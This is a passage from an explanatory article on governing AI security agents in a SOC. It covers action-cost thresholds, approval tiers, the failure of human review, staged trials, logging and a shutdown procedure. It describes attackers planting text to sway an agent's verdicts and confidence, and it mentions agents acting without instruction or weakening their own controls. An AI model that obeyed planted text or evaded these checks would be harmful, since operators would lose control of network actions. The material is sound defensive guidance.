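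ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes Chismon's proposal to rate the risk of each defensive action and automate the least risky first. These are often actions that only advise a person. Chismon also warned that researchers still need ways to prove that a "low risk" action is in fact low risk. For example, before letting an agent block unused routes into a network, an organisation would have to show that it knows every route its clients use.

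### A threshold for each action

None of this guidance specifies how sure an agent must be before it acts, but a simple calculation gives a starting point. Let p be the probability that the alert is true, L the loss that acting prevents if it is true, and C the cost of acting if it is false. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pL, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Acting is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as

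p > C/(C + L).

Suppose acting on a true alert prevents a loss of $50,000. If isolating an uncompromised workstation costs $2,000 in lost work, isolation is worthwhile when the probability that the alert is true exceeds 2,000/52,000, or about 4%. If isolating an uncompromised server that takes customers' orders costs $500,000, the threshold is 500,000/550,000, or about 91%. The same evidence can therefore justify isolating the workstation but not the server.

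L has to be a net figure, because isolating a server interrupts its service even when the alert is true. If the outage costs $500,000 either way, an L of $50,000 means the intruder would otherwise have caused $550,000 of damage. If the intruder would have caused less than $500,000 of damage, isolating the server costs more than it saves at any value of p.

The threshold is only a break-even point. At 4%, the company would isolate about 25 uncompromised workstations for each compromised one. The formula counts 25 outages as 25 times as bad as one, but they could be much worse if they all hit the same department on the same morning.

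Instead of acting at once, an agent can often ask an analyst first. Suppose the analyst always decides correctly, and let D be the part of the loss that occurs while the agent waits. If the analyst's time costs little by comparison, acting at once is better only when p > C/(C + D). The table applies this threshold to a slow attack and a fast one.

| | Workstation | Server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting wrongly (C) | $2,000 | $500,000 |
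| Threshold compared with doing nothing (L = $50,000) | 4% | 91% |
| Threshold compared with asking first, slow attack (D = $10,000) | 17% | 98% |
| Threshold compared with asking first, fast attack (D = $45,000) | 4% | 92% |

A fast attack greatly weakens the case for asking before isolating a workstation. It makes little difference for the server, because a mistaken outage costs much more than the intrusion. Speed is therefore a good reason to skip approval only when a mistaken action would cost little or the intrusion threatens a much larger loss. If isolating the server would prevent a loss of $10 million, the threshold for isolating it rather than doing nothing falls to about 5%.

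### When the attacker shapes the evidence

A SOC would normally estimate p from past cases. If 95 of the last 100 alerts of one kind were true, p is 95%, which is high enough to isolate the server when the alternative is doing nothing. This estimate assumes that new alerts arise in the same way as old ones. An attacker who learns which evidence triggers an isolation can produce that evidence. If the attacker adds 20 false alerts to the next 100, only 95 of 120 are true. The real p is then 79%, which is below the threshold, but the SOC's estimate is still 95%.

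The attacker can also aim all 20 false alerts at the order server, where each wrongful isolation would cost $500,000. The 95% may come mostly from workstations, where mistakes cost little, so most alerts about the order server could then be false.

The agent's stated confidence does not solve this problem, because planted text can change both the verdict and the confidence. An attacker who wants an outage will try to raise the agent's confidence, and an intruder who wants to stay on a server will try to lower it with an innocent explanation. Raising the confidence required to act without approval therefore makes it harder to trigger an outage but easier for an intruder to stay.

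A better estimate uses only evidence that the attacker cannot write, such as a firewall's own record of a connection. The SOC can also cap the damage from a wrong estimate by limiting the enforcement component, the ordinary software that carries out the agent's requests. If this component allows at most five workstation isolations an hour, an attacker who can fake any evidence can cause at most $10,000 of outages in that hour. A similar cap would not make automatic isolation of the order server safe, because a single mistake there costs $500,000.

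### Five levels of approval

The table sorts actions by how easily staff can undo them, how far their effects reach, and what independent evidence they need. Independent evidence means a record that the attacker cannot write to.

| Authority | Can staff undo it? | Reach | Independent evidence | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | It changes nothing on the network. | One case | None | Search logs, add findings to a case, raise an alert's severity |
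| Automatic with expiry | Yes, within minutes | One workstation, ordinary account or outside address | One record | Isolate a workstation for an hour, block an outside address for an hour, close a low-severity alert until related activity appears |
| One approval | Yes, but the disruption is costly | One server or privileged account | One record, which the approver checks | Isolate a server, suspend an administrator's account |
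| Two approvals | Slowly or only in part | Many users or a whole site | Two records from separate sources | Rebuild a server, reset every password, disconnect a site |
| Never | No, or the action weakens the agent's own controls | Any | No evidence is sufficient | Delete logs or backups, change the agent's permissions, edit the list of protected machines |

If an action's properties match more than one row, the strictest row applies. For example, blocking the network's gateway is easy to undo and involves a single address, but it needs two approvals because it cuts off the whole site. If the independent evidence required for an automatic action is missing, the agent has to ask a person.

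An expiry time on an isolation limits the harm from a mistake that nobody notices, but an intruder can wait for the isolation to end. The software should therefore notify an analyst beforehand, so that the analyst can extend it.

The last row is stricter on logs than the advice from ASD's ACSC and its partners, who would let a person approve a request to delete them. Under the table's rule, a person can delete logs only with their own credentials and outside the agent's system. The six agencies do recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges.

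Ransomware may not leave time to get approval before isolating a server. The server's owner can instead approve isolation in advance under exact conditions, for example when one sensor detects the rapid encryption of many files and the storage system confirms it. The trigger should come directly from these two systems, because text planted by an attacker could influence an agent's verdict.

### How approval fails

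Approval protects the network only if the approver would refuse a bad request. AI Now Institute argues that automation bias and "prompt fatigue" prevent people from intervening meaningfully under time pressure. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap Why Human Oversight Fails Agentic Workforce* describes the reviewer of a very fast agent as a vulnerability. Both claims are plausible, but AI Now Institute did not measure the effect.

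Analysts can stop checking requests carefully because there are too many. An agent that sends 400 requests in an eight-hour shift leaves a single analyst 72 seconds for each. Checking a firewall record may take longer, so the analyst may read only the agent's reason. Analysts can also approve requests out of habit. If 99 of every 100 requests are correct, an analyst who approves everything is almost always right, and few errors reveal that the checking has stopped. An attacker can exploit both the volume and the habit by triggering many genuine requests before the one the attacker wants approved.

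Requiring two approvers helps only if they decide separately, since a second approver who sees the first approval may follow it. The software should therefore show both approvers the evidence but hide the first decision until the second person has decided.

A SOC can measure these failures by planting false requests and comparing how often analysts approve them in quiet and busy periods. Suppose analysts approve 5 of 50 false requests when they handle 10 requests an hour, and 15 of 50 when they handle 50 an hour. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the SOC should send analysts fewer requests an hour. At a 30% approval rate, each false request to isolate the order server still has an expected cost of $150,000.

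The approval software can also record how long each decision takes and whether the approver opened the evidence. Approvals made within five seconds, without opening the evidence, are a much clearer warning that review is failing than a high approval rate. An agent may be right 99% of the time, so a 99% approval rate alone is not a sign of failure.

Letting the agent take some actions without approval, such as isolating a workstation for an hour, gives analysts more time to review requests about servers. Each request should name the machine, the services that depend on it and how to undo the action. The approval software should take these facts from the company's inventory, not from the agent's text. If nobody responds in time, the software should call another person and never treat silence as approval.

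### A staged trial

The company with the compromised web server could introduce its agent in four stages:

1. The agent proposes actions, but nobody carries them out. The SOC compares the proposals with what its analysts decided.
2. Analysts see each proposal and approve or reject it.
3. The agent isolates workstations in one department without approval, but only during office hours. Turner reports that NCSC suggests starting at these times because more people are available to oversee the agent.
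4. The company extends this to other departments, nights and weekends.

The SOC needs a condition for moving to each new stage. For example, an agent would have to make 32 correct proposals in a row to show with 95% confidence that more than 91% of its proposals to isolate a server are right. Servers seldom need isolating, so this could take years. Even a perfect record would not show that the agent resists manipulation, because ordinary alerts may contain no planted text, so the SOC also has to run its attack tests.

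After any change to the model, its instructions or its tools, the agent should return to the first stage until it passes the same tests again. A provider may replace a hosted model on its own schedule, so the SOC should lock the model version where the provider allows it, and keep the old version available while it tests the new one.

### Records and shutdown

To help investigators reconstruct an incident, logs should record the model version, the operator's instructions, every tool result as the agent received it, each action and its outcome, and any approvers and the information they saw. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and CISA recommends keeping logs on a separate, tamper-protected platform. The agent also needs its own identity, because actions under a shared account can look like an employee's work.

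The six agencies warn that complete records can become very large. If storage runs short, the tool results and actions are more useful than the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect why it acted. The records also contain any planted text the agent read, so a second LLM that investigates the first needs the same protection against that text.

NCSC advises organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, and warns that stopping its process may not be enough. The company could shut its agent down in this order:

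1. The enforcement component rejects every new request from the agent.
2. Staff revoke the agent's keys, access tokens and open sessions, along with those of any helper agents.
3. Staff cut its network access and its connection to the model.
4. They save its context and records for the investigation.
5. They review the alerts it closed and the actions still in force.

The first step precedes the others because it immediately stops changes to the network. Short-lived credentials are a backup, since any key that staff overlook will soon expire. The SOC should practise the whole procedure, including at night, and measure how long it takes.

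National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten practices that the NSA, CISA and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published on 16 October 2026 for such incidents. The practices include drills and ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but deployers can use them too.

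One definition of a control incident covers only actions that nobody instructed, so it excludes an agent that obeys planted text. A SOC's plan should cover both cases, because the staff who stop the agent may not know at first whether it followed an attacker's instructions or went wrong by itself.

### Working without the agent

The SOC also has to keep working when the agent is unavailable, whether because staff stopped it, the model refuses to answer or the provider is down. An attacker may cause the interruption by using up the organisation's token quota, which the agencies call a denial-of-tokens attack in guidance described by ExecutiveGov. They recommend spreading work across several providers and advise operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual fallbacks ready. A second provider helps during an outage but may not help against planted text, which could affect both models.

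Staffing limits what a manual fallback can do. In the earlier cost example, the agent investigates 200 alerts a day. If an analyst needs 30 minutes per alert, replacing the agent would take 100 hours of work a day, or more than 12 eight-hour shifts. If 20 of the alerts are high severity, those take ten hours in total, which two analysts can manage. The other 180 should stay open until the agent is running again or more staff arrive, while the fixed rules continue to contain known threats.

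The company can test this plan by switching the agent off for a day every few months. The exercise would show how quickly the backlog grows and whether analysts can still investigate an intrusion by searching the SIEM themselves.
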